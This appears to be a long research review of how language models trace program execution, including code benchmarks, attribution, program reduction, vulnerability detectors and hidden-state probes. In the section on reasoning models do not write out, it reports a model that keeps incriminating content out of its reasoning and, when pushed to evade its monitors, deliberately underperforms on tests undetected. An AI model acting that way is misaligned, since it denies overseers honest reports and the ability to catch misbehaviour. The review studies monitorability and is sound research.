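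The direct-prompt result does not hold for all the models. Four of them answered 62% to 68% of the state questions correctly without writing out any steps. One of the four was Claude 3.7, which was far worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs, so it would be surprising if GPT-5 were really so much less able to work out program states. Asking GPT-5 for written steps closed the gap completely, so the direct prompt probably failed to elicit an ability GPT-5 had. Similarly, Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 began to name errors correctly once the prompt mentioned them.

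When models write out their steps, superficial execution looks more general, because no model got more than 68% of the states right. But seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68%, although their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Because models of such different ability scored about the same on states, the questions may be limiting their scores. One sample question that Gao and colleagues gave to the question-writing models asks for the value of `total` "given the input row [10, -1, 5]". The expected answer is 16, because an earlier row has already contributed 6. A model that considered only the given row would answer 10.

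The combined scores also suggest a problem with the questions. If getting the outputs right were unrelated to getting the states right, the combined score would be close to the product of the two averages. For GPT-5 with written steps, that product is 57.1%, and the actual score is 55.8%. The two figures are within about three points of each other for every model and both prompts, so the models did hardly any better on states in the problems where they got all the outputs right.

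Models' scores for predicting a program's output were not linked to their scores on questions about its states during execution. Models may have reached the outputs without passing through the states, but unclear or wrongly marked questions would explain the result at least as well. A difficult program should be harder on both measures whatever method a model uses, and that alone should link the scores. The kind of question hardly mattered. When models wrote out their steps, the average score was between 66% and 69% for questions about arithmetic, conditions, the history of a variable and the points where loops end.

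The published percentages fit a set of 91 problems, not 60, so they may come from a different version of the benchmark. CoRE shows that a model can give correct outputs while answering questions about states incorrectly, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a capable model that has room to reason.

### Longer runs and newer models

The Intent Computing benchmark, from October 2026, covers newer models and much longer runs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. The researchers turned off tools and code execution. For each case, they asked for the program's output on two inputs, one with a shorter run and one with a longer run. They also asked for the values of selected variables at two points in the longer run, one partway through a loop and one just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers,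 with missing answers counted as wrong.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
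| Qwen3.8 27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four models did worse on the longer runs, and worse still on the states. In the Python cases, where the program text was identical, switching to the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. The state scores are harder to compare with the output scores, because a state answer usually requires several correct values in a fixed format. Some outputs may also be easy to guess. Qwen3.8 with reasoning off got about 13% of the outputs right on both shorter and longer runs, but none of the states.

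A correct answer on a long run does not prove that a model traced the program. One of the contest programs loops over a string of 0s and 1s, adding a number to the variable `ans` on each pass. Given a string of 1,002 characters that alternates between 0 and 1, it prints 251,502. Working through the first few passes is enough to notice that every even-numbered pass adds 2 and every odd-numbered pass adds one less than its own number. The total is therefore 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000, which is 250,500, plus 501 twos. The same pattern gives the value of `ans` halfway through, 63,250 after 501 passes, so a correct intermediate value doesn't prove step-by-step tracing either.

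If models went through every step, with a small and constant chance of a slip at each, doubling the number of steps should nearly double the errors. The researchers compared Python programs within each task and adjusted for differences between models and for the size of the program state. Doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by about 5%, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to an 11% rise. Models may well be using patterns like the one above, or recognising familiar algorithms. But the programs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether they are, and the researchers say that accuracy cannot show which strategy a model used.

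The models failed almost completely on some code. On 30 runs of a network algorithm from the Python library NetworkX, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly. All six were about outputs, and no other setting answered any question correctly. This is only one routine, and the benchmark does not include GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's latest models.

### Writing code and tracing it

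Newer models are better than older ones at both writing and tracing code, but improving one skill does not necessarily improve the other. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of its Code World Model with and without execution traces of Python programs. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the traces raised its score on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real faults in software projects, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

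The model got far better at tracing but no better at repair. This is a single comparison in one fairly small model, and Meta trained the model further before measuring repair, which could have hidden some benefit.

Gao and colleagues found that models generally predicted outputs best for programs written by a model from their own family. OpenAI's models scored 98.2% on programs by OpenAI models, with partial credit for problems where they got only some versions right. Models may follow code better when it looks like the code they would write. Differences in problem difficulty are a less likely explanation. The programs from different families cannot all cover the same problems, since only 21 came from Qwen and 74 came from OpenAI, but easier problems should help every model, not just those from the family that wrote the solutions.

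But writing a correct program did not guarantee reliable tracing. Claude 3.7 wrote 41 of the 255 programs in CoRE. With the direct prompt, it predicted every output correctly for only 12% of the problems. The standard for tracing is stricter, because a model has to get about 33 predictions right but needs to write a correct program only once.

### What written reasoning shows

A model that writes out the value of `total` after each pass of a loop can use that text in the next step. If it doesn't write these values, it has to do all the work for the first token of its answer in its hidden states, which go through a limited number of layers. A long loop may need more sequential steps than those layers allow. Once the model has written "total is 3", its attention heads can read that value, and the next pass needs only a single test and perhaps one addition.

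The large differences between reasoning settings fit this account. In the Intent Computing benchmark, turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the reasoning helps produce the answers. It doesn't show that the written steps are responsible for the gain, because a model that writes more tokens also does more computation, regardless of their content. Providers also define their reasoning settings differently.

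A model can also write a trace to fit an answer it reached another way. It might settle on 8 as soon as it reads `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])`, then write a trace that ends in 8 to match. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska judged the reasoning behind some correct predictions to be flawed. In those cases, at least part of the written reasoning did not produce the right answer, unless two mistakes happened to cancel out.

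Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they had models check their answers and then revise their reasoning. The check sometimes marked a correct output as incorrect, and the models then readily changed intermediate steps that had been right. The models' account of the run should have depended on the program, but it depended on what they had been told about the answer. This doesn't show that their original reasoning was also written to fit an answer, and people too may doubt correct work when told it is wrong.

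A better test would be to alter the trace and let the model continue. Suppose a model has written that `total` is 3 after the first pass, and a researcher changes this to 4. If the model then answers 9 instead of 8, it is using the written value. If it still answers 8, it either detected the error or was not relying on the trace. Neither CoRE nor the Intent Computing benchmark includes edits like this, so their results don't show how much a capable model uses the trace it writes.

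### Reasoning that models do not write out

The strongest models now need written reasoning less than their predecessors did. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post of 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey worries that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because more of the thinking will happen inside the network.

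Lindsey also points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text. These findings concern misbehaviour and monitoring, and do not measure how well Astra can trace a program silently.

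Improvements in basic training seem to be part of the cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that OpenAI's models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the later rounds of training. Some changes in network design also improve reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is strong and consistent.

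The same post cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. If so, Astra can carry out more steps in sequence before it writes anything. Written traces help other models get around their limit on such steps.

The closest figures on code come from GPT-5.6 Sol at its minimal reasoning setting. It correctly predicted 46% of the outputs on shorter runs and 33% on longer ones, well ahead of DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.8 with reasoning off. It reported the state after the loop correctly in only 12% of cases. The minimal setting may still allow a little reasoning, so these figures may overstate what the model can do in its hidden states alone.

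A short or missing trace is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model did not follow the program. If Mythos 5.2 answered 8 with no explanation, it might have recognised a familiar function, or it might have worked out 3, 3 and 8 internally. Finding out which would require looking for those values in its hidden states, which only Anthropic can do.

### How programmers compare

Programmers also give right answers without tracing every line. An expert who recognises the running total in `sum_odd` may never think about the value of `total` after the second pass. If the expert then answered a question about the program's state carelessly, this could count as superficial execution by CoRE's definition.

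Pennington found that professional programmers also make many mistakes about program state, though they had to answer from memory, while the models had the code in front of them.

A programmer who has taken a shortcut can usually go back and trace the function properly when asked about a particular step. GPT-5 did this much better with written steps than without them, but still appeared to get a third of CoRE's state questions wrong. Gao and colleagues had human experts check those questions but did not test programmers on them, so it is unclear how many a careful person would get right.

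Execution traces made Code World Model much better at predicting outputs but did not help it fix more bugs. One reason may be that a coding agent can run the program, just as most programmers would add a print statement or open a debugger rather than work through 501 passes of a loop by hand.

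## Methods that find which parts of the code drive an output

Rewriting a program or asking for a trace gives hints about what a model relied on, but other methods tie an output to particular parts of the code. Researchers can read the model's attention weights, score how much each token contributed, delete code until the answer changes, or estimate the effect of one feature of the code while adjusting for others. The main results come from small networks, with at most 3.7 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated them on a current frontier model.

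### Reading attention weights

Suppose that one attention head, processing the `total` in `return total`, puts 0.6 of its weight on the `total` in `total += x`. This might mean that the model has found where the returned value comes from. To check such interpretations across many programs, researchers treat the weights as a graph, linking two tokens whenever the weight between them is above some threshold. They compare these links with known relations, such as two tokens sharing a small part of the syntax tree, or a value flowing from one variable to another. Precision is the share of a head's links that match a real relation, and recall is the share of real relations that the head links.

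*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) argues that earlier work used this method badly. A common threshold was 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of the attention weights. The best-scoring heads had high precision but low recall. High precision is easy to get because a token almost always has a syntactic relation to the next one on its line. A head that always attended to the next token would link `total` to `=` and `=` to `0`, and would have high precision without capturing anything else about the program's structure. The study used a threshold of 0.05, which gave the best balance of precision and recall.

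With that threshold, the models captured 30–40% of syntactic relations and about 50% of data-flow relations in Python code. They included CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGen, and ranged from 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. Most of the missing links were between syntactic tokens and names. In one condition, the keyword `if` attended to `is` but not to the variable `ignore`. In `if x % 2 == 1`, the equivalent would be a link from `if` to `==` but not to `x`. The study concludes that such models cannot work out which path a program will take, and that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers, the type of network that nearly all current language models use.

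That conclusion goes too far. The study judged each layer by its single best head, so it could miss a relation that several heads share. Information about `x` could also reach `if` in two steps, through `==`. The larger and fine-tuned models captured fewer relations than the small ones, although they did better on benchmarks. The study attributes this to shortcuts and memorisation, but attention maps may be a poor guide to how the better models work. GPT-5.6 Sol's 93% on shorter runs of contest programs is also hard to reconcile with a fundamental limitation.

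Later layers may also ignore the information that a head draws in. Researchers have to remove or change a token to find out whether it affects the output.

### Scoring each token's contribution

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Let v(S) be the probability that the model gives to `total` after `return` when it can see only the parts in the set S. With n parts in all, forming the set N, the score of part i is

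φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. In other words, someone reveals the parts one at a time, notes how much the probability rises when part i appears, and averages this over every possible order. Here is an invented example with only two parts:

| Lines the model can see | Probability of `total` |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
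| `total = 0` | 0.7 |
| `total += x` | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The line `total = 0` raises the probability by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.35. The score of `total += x` is 0.45. The two scores sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting just one of the lines would lower the probability by only 0.1 or 0.2, because the other line produces most of the rise by itself. Someone who deleted one line at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

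Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical as code gets longer. Even `sum_odd` has 25 words and symbols before its final `total`, and these form more than 33 million subsets. Researchers can estimate the scores from a sample of orders, but in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025) still think Shapley values require too much computation for large evaluations. They also reject saliency maps, which score each token by how much the output changes when the token's vector changes slightly, because small edits to the input can make the scores inconsistent.

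Their own method, CodeQ, looks for a small set of tokens, called a rationale, that is enough to produce the prediction. It starts with no tokens visible and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote, stopping when that token becomes the model's top choice. In the invented example, it would stop after adding `total += x`, leaving out a line with a Shapley value of 0.35. A rationale is therefore one sufficient explanation, not a full list of what the model used.

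CodeQ then sorts the tokens into concepts such as loops, operators, punctuation and nouns, and combines the results from many programs. The grouping can show when a model makes a good prediction for a bad reason. In one case the model wrote `else`, and the rationale included two instances of "if" that came from English text in the prompt, not from a conditional in the code.

Palacio and colleagues applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters that solves 3.8% of HumanEval's exercises at the first attempt. CodeQ's rationales contained more punctuation and indentation than conditionals or assertions, so the researchers suggested that the model may depend on tokens with little meaning. But punctuation and indentation make up much of any Python program, so their frequency is weak evidence. CodeQ also explains a slightly different model from the original, because the researchers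 first had to train the model for another 60,000 steps with many tokens missing so that it could handle incomplete programs.

They also tested CodeQ with 37 developers and researchers, who first marked the tokens that they thought responsible for a prediction and then saw CodeQ's rationales. The overlap between the two sets, meaning the tokens in both divided by the tokens in either, was 0.074 for completing Python code and 0.306 for writing Java tests. Two sets of 15 tokens with two in common would score 0.071. Yet 53.6% of participants agreed with the explanations for code completion. So people often accepted explanations quite unlike their own, and their approval says little about whether an explanation is accurate. (Eye tracking offers another comparison with people, which a later section covers.)

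### Deleting code until the prediction changes

Program reduction starts with the whole program and removes code piece by piece. Suppose a model predicts the name `sum_odd` from a function's body. A reduction tool deletes `total = 0` and runs the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the tool leaves the line out and tries deleting something else, such as the `if` test. It stops when any further deletion would change the prediction.

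*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) improved on an older method that deletes stretches of text without regard to grammar. Only about 10% of the programs it produced were valid. The new method deletes whole branches of the syntax tree, so every intermediate program is valid. On average, it removed 20% more tokens in 70% fewer steps.

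The tests used code2vec and code2seq, two networks from 2019 that predict a Java method's name from paths through its syntax tree. For methods named `main`, the tokens that most often survived in code2seq's reduced programs were `void`, `String` and `args`. For methods named `init`, `void` was the only token that survived in at least half of the reduced programs. Many Java methods contain `void`, so its presence alone can't explain why the model predicted `init`.

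The result also depends on how the tool deletes code. Code2seq predicted the name `main` for one method, and Rabin and colleagues reduced the method in three ways. Deleting characters left the name `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting branches of the tree left the method's signature. Each remainder was enough for the model to predict `main`, so none was the only reason for the prediction.

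Wang and Wang (2021), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, studied the same two networks and found that two statements or fewer were almost always enough to preserve the prediction. The median length of the remaining code was 9 to 16 tokens, depending on the network and the dataset. In two methods that code2seq correctly named `saveBitmapToFile`, the remaining statements closed a file or displayed messages such as "save to file succeeded". Neither set included the call to `compress`, which does the saving. They then built new programs by adding unrelated loops and calculations around the remaining statements, and code2seq often still predicted `saveBitmapToFile`.

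This is strong evidence that code2vec and code2seq did not work out what a method does as a whole, but weak evidence about current models. Both networks were small, processed one method at a time, and only had to predict its name, which a programmer can often do from a line or two as well. Reduction also checks only whether the top prediction stays the same. The model's confidence in that prediction could fall from 90% to 30% as code is deleted, which would mean that the deleted code had mattered.

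### Checking a score with a deletion test

A high score is a claim about the model, and researchers can test it by deleting the tokens with the highest scores:

drop = p(y | x) − p(y | x without its k highest-scoring tokens)

Here x is the program and y is the original output. If the scores are right, deleting the k highest-scoring tokens should lower the probability of y much more than deleting k tokens at random. Keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens should leave the probability nearly unchanged. The comparison with random deletions is essential because a program with missing tokens looks unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the probability. Deleting several tokens together also helps when one line can stand in for another, as in the invented example.

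Rabin and colleagues ran a similar check by renaming variables to `var`. Renaming any variable in the original programs changed code2seq's prediction in 14% of cases. Renaming only the variables that reduction had marked as important changed it in 38%, so reduction had found names that mattered more than most. Renaming variables in the reduced programs, where little else was left to support the prediction, changed it in 65%. This last figure is a share of the renamed versions of the reduced programs, not of the input programs, as their abstract states.

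A score can pass these tests without showing that the model understands the token. Suppose a model answers 8 for `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])`, and `x % 2 == 1` has a high score that a deletion test confirms. The model may have tested each number, or it may only have recognised the usual way of writing a test for odd numbers. Changing the 2 to a 3, which makes 4 the right answer, would help show which it did.

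### Adjusting for confounders

A different question is whether a feature of code, such as a bug, generally makes a model predict worse. Comparing buggy code with correct code can mislead. Suppose a model predicts 80% of tokens correctly in short functions and 60% in long ones, with or without bugs. If 80% of the buggy functions are long but only 20% of the correct ones are, the model will score 64% on buggy code and 76% on correct code, even though the bugs have no effect. Length is a confounder, meaning that it is related to both the bugs and the score.

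Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, used causal inference to correct for this. If T is the feature, Y the model's performance and z the confounder, the ordinary comparison uses

p(Y | T = t) = Σ p(Y | t, z) p(z | t)

and the adjusted one uses

p(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ p(Y | t, z) p(z)

with both sums running over the values of z. The only difference is in the last term. The adjusted version gives buggy and correct functions the same mix of lengths, half short and half long in the example, so both groups score 70% and the estimated effect is zero.

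One study examined small recurrent networks and versions of GPT-2 trained on Java. The models' losses on buggy and repaired methods seemed very different. The distance between the two loss distributions was 0.73 for a recurrent network and 0.67 for a six-layer GPT-2, where 0 means identical. After adjustment for confounders such as the number of lines, loops and returns, the average effect of buggy versus repaired code on the loss was −0.0003 and −0.0002, respectively. The researchers concluded that confounders had produced the apparent effect.

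The contrast may have a simpler explanation than confounding. The paper calculated these distances after repeatedly resampling the data. If it compared the averages of the resampled sets, a tiny difference could look large, because averages over tens of thousands of methods barely vary. The repaired methods were also versions of the buggy ones, so the two groups should already have been similar in length and structure. The adjusted result, that bugs hardly affected these models, is more convincing than the claim that confounding explains the contrast.

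Changes in wording and layout seemed to affect the model's loss. For pairs of methods that differed only in things like names, literals, types and spacing, more edits went with a larger difference in loss (correlations of 0.45 to 0.60), and Palacio and colleagues judged the relationship causal. The analysis can also be inconclusive. Removing comments correlated strongly with performance on some kinds of token, but the adjusted estimates changed when the researchers added a random confounder or dropped part of the data, so they drew no causal conclusion. Such checks are useful, but adjustment can account only for confounders that researchers have measured.

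### Vulnerability detectors that are right for the wrong reason

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Many vulnerability detectors are models that classify a single function as vulnerable or not. A repair often changes only a small part of the function, such as by adding a check on the length of an input. A detector that has found the flaw should change its answer after the repair.

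Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested this with six detectors, including CodeBERT, UniXcoder and VulBERTa. Their average accuracy was 65.7% on the standard test, but 43.4% on a set containing vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, below the 50% expected from guessing. A detector that ignored the repair would give both versions the same answer and score 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have got both versions wrong in at least 41% of the pairs, which means something in the code was misleading it. Some labels were also wrong. In a sample of 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they could confirm a flaw in only 68.

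They also made harmless edits to the functions. Renaming had little effect, but reordering a function's parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector. Training a detector on functions with the same edit recovered about two-thirds of the average accuracy loss, but training it on a different edit increased that loss. The detectors had learned to handle a particular edit rather than to ignore harmless edits in general.

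In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) went further and ignored the structure of the code. They trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. Training took 30 minutes on a laptop. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Word counts only | State-of-the-art detector |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
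| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On the first two datasets, a detector could get close to the best published scores without analyzing what the code does. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the published detectors work that way. On DiverseVul, word counts were nearly useless.

The task itself may also be flawed. Risse and colleagues examined 151 functions that really were vulnerable, and none could be identified as vulnerable without seeing other code. One function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if that is zero, but its callers might never pass a zero. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they could also invent a context that would make the function vulnerable. A security expert shown one of these functions alone could say only that it looked risky, and perhaps that is all a detector can learn from such data.

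Program reduction gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. Suneja and others (2021), as described by Rabin and colleagues, reduced functions that a detector had flagged and checked whether the flaw was still there. Sometimes the flaw was gone but the detector still flagged the code. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) reports that words such as `malloc` and `memcpy`, which allocate and copy memory, can lead language models to describe familiar vulnerabilities in safe code. A deletion test would confirm that `memcpy` mattered to such a model, but it would show the same for a model that had properly compared the length of the copy with the size of the buffer.

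Newer general models do much better than chance, but they raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested several on 150 samples, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe. Codex 5.3 classified 83.3% of the samples correctly and flagged 15.3% of the safe ones as vulnerable. Opus 4.7 classified 78.0% correctly. It found 71 of the vulnerable samples but also flagged 26 of the safe ones. GPT-5.4 classified 70.7% correctly. The false alarms could come from superficial cues or from caution, and accuracy alone can't show which.

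Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions are a better test, and large language models still rarely get both versions right, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In the paper's own preliminary study, the models made almost no mistakes about the local structure of the code but went wrong in judging whether it was safe. These models seem to have more trouble drawing conclusions from the code than reading it.

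## Probes that read program structure and state from hidden layers

Attribution can show that the line `total += x` in `sum_odd` mattered to a model's answer, but not whether the model kept a running total. To look for that total, researchers train a probe on the model's hidden states. Most of the results below come from open models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the studies tested a current frontier model.

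### Training a probe on the running total

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model holds the value of `total` after the second pass of the loop. The researcher writes thousands of calls to `sum_odd`, each with a list of three single digits, and runs them in Python to get the right value for each. After two passes, the total can take 15 different values. The researcher then gives each call to the model and records one hidden state, the vector h for the last token of the prompt at, say, layer 14. (The loop appears only once in the text, so no token belongs to the second pass alone.)

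The probe turns this vector into a probability for each of the 15 values:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table with one row of weights for each of the 15 values, and b is a list with one number for each value. Multiplying h by a row of W and adding the matching number from b gives a score for that value. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all 15 exponentials, so the results add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to make the right value as probable as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new lists, and repeats the procedure for other layers and other passes.

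This probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Some researchers add a hidden layer or two, which lets the probe detect more complicated patterns but also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from h.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, used linear probes to find the layer at which the answer to a short Python program first becomes readable. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 15 other models. Their probe chose among the ten digits and an eleventh option for "no digit", so that it didn't have to guess a digit from the early layers. (A readable answer is not necessarily one that the model can use, which the next section takes up.)

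Even a linear probe can do a surprising amount of calculation. Suppose the hidden state records only which digits are in the list, and the model has not added any of them. The probe can give each odd digit a weight equal to its value and each even digit a weight of zero, then add the weights of the first two digits to get a sum s. It can then score each possible value v as vs − v²/2, which is always highest when v = s. For [3, 4, 5], s is 3, and the value 3 scores 4.5, while 2 and 4 each score 4. The probe would be right every time, even though the model never tested whether a number was odd.

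### Controls

One control trains the same kind of probe on random labels instead of the real ones. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in 2019 for probes that predict parts of speech, giving each word a randomly chosen part of speech. In the example, the researcher would give each pair of opening digits a random total. If the probe did nearly as well on these as on the real totals, it would be flexible enough to memorise the pairs, and its accuracy on the real totals would mean little. But this control would miss a probe that does the addition itself. That probe would do badly on random totals, because they are not the sums of the digits, and would therefore seem to have found the real total in the hidden layer.

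Researchers can also train the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Random layers transform the input without erasing it, so the probe can often still recover a good deal of information from them. Only the probe's extra accuracy on the trained model can come from what that model learned.

A token baseline predicts the label from the program's text alone, without the network. For `sum_odd`, a linear classifier given the digits would get every total right, so this function is a poor choice for the experiment. A version that resets `total` to zero whenever it passes 10 would be better, since the state would no longer be a simple sum.

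### Syntax and names in the early code models

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) designed eight probing tasks, each with a simple baseline. They tested five code models with 60 to 400 million parameters (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeGPT2) and BERT, which was trained on ordinary text. One task was to predict a token's place in the syntax tree, and the baseline always picked the most common place for that token. Another was to predict the depth of the whole tree, with the number of tokens as the baseline. For a task about scope, they inserted a print statement into a Java function, and the task was to predict whether the printed variable still existed at that point.

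The probes clearly beat the baselines on syntax, scope, data flow and variable names. They barely beat the baselines at telling readable from unreadable code and correct from incorrect solutions to a contest problem. BERT did about as well as the code models on both of these tasks. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that code models encode the basic properties of code but lack a deeper understanding of what it does.

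The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin because it comes from only 934 contest solutions and 200 samples rated for readability. For both tasks, Troshin and Chirkova also averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a program, which could easily blur the effect of a single wrong character.

BERT is often harder for code models to beat than a token baseline. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, were surprised by the "slim margin" between models that had been exposed to code and models that should know nothing about it. In *INSPECT* (2023), most of the code models beat BERT on only seven of 15 tasks. BERT presumably does well because its hidden states encode which tokens are present and which are near each other, and in code this information reveals much of the structure.

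*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) sets a more demanding task. Its probe had to predict the position of every node in the syntax tree, the positions of the node's children, and a vector describing the node, which together are enough to rebuild the tree. The paper tested small networks that detect duplicated code or write summaries and comments. These networks had learned some abstract syntax relevant to their tasks, but their representation of the full syntax was limited. Adding parameters helped up to a point but also led to overfitting. A network that only has to detect duplicates may not need a complete tree, so this result is weak evidence about general language models.

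### Groupings without preset labels

A probe can find only what a researcher chooses to look for. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) add that code's syntax is so regular that a probe can score well without showing that the model has formed any abstraction. For example, the word after `for` in a Python loop is nearly always a variable, so a probe could label it correctly by detecting the `for` before it.

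Sharma and colleagues instead sorted tokens into 350 clusters by the similarity of their hidden states, then looked at what the tokens in each cluster had in common. They used K-means, a standard method that assigns each hidden-state vector to the nearest of 350 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The vectors came from 30,000 programs and three models: CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

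Some clusters grouped tokens by spelling, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. Others grouped them by grammar, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`, or by purpose, such as `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. In 328 of the 350 clusters from CodeBERT's last layer, at least 90% of the tokens had the same syntactic label, but the clusters captured only half of the labels. Further training the model to label nodes of the syntax tree raised these figures to 341 clusters and 76% of the labels.

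The objection that Sharma and colleagues raise against probes also partly applies to the clusters. In Java, `public` and `private` appear in the same positions, so a method that looked only at neighbouring words would also group them. The symbol `<` is a better example, since the clusters separate its uses as a comparison, as a bracket around a type, and as part of the tag that opens PHP code. The symbol is the same each time, so the difference must come from context, although for the PHP tag the next character would be enough.

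Sharma and colleagues also edited the programs in ways meant to preserve their behaviour and checked whether the clusters changed. They measured the change as 1 minus the average overlap (the number of tokens in both versions of a cluster divided by the number in either). It averaged 0.288, with about 0.33 for renamed identifiers and up to 0.47 for reordered statements. At 0.47, the old and new versions shared only about half their tokens, though Sharma and colleagues call the clusters robust. Some of the change might have occurred without any edit, because k-means can give different clusters from one run to the next.

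### Representations shared across programming languages

If a model represents the meaning of code separately from its syntax, a probe trained on Python should also work on Java. North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, tested this with variable types in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. In each model, they found attention heads that link a variable's name to the word for its type, such as `int`, in Python, Java and Go alike. They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict the type from the hidden state at the variable's name.

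In Llama 2 and GPT-J, every probe was at least 95% accurate on every language. Transfer was weaker in Pythia:

| Probe trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| Java | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Go | 99% | 72% | 100% |

North and colleagues then switched off the heads they had found and tested the same probes again. The Python probes' accuracy on Python fell to between 30% and 55%, depending on the model, while the Java probes were still at least 85% accurate on Java. The researchers suggest that models may convert other languages into something like Python, but say this needs more investigation.

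The results show that the same heads do this job in all three languages, but are weaker evidence that the models have a language-independent concept of type. The heads take their information from the word for the type, and `int` is the same in Python, Java and Go, while `str`, `String` and `string` are nearly the same. A Python probe might only recognise a copy of the word. A better test would use declarations that omit the type, such as Go's `x := 3`.

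Other studies also find a mixture of shared and separate parts. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) had two Llama-based models translate between programming languages and converted their intermediate hidden states into words. In the second half of the intermediate layers, the likely words were English, including programming keywords. This may be evidence against Python being the common form, but Python uses so many English words that the two are hard to tell apart. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found neurons that specialise in one programming language, neurons that matter for all of them, and shared concepts in the middle layers.

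The amount of sharing differs between models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as `def` and `fn`, which both define a function. A DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each used some of the same neurons for both members of a pair, but DeepSeek shared 1.94 times as much. Spelling is less likely to explain the overlap here, though `def` and `fn` occur in similar positions.

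### A model trained on robot programs

General language models may have seen execution traces and explanations of code in their training data, so any program state a probe finds in their hidden layers could come from that data. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The paper's version of Karel had an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It had no loops or conditions.

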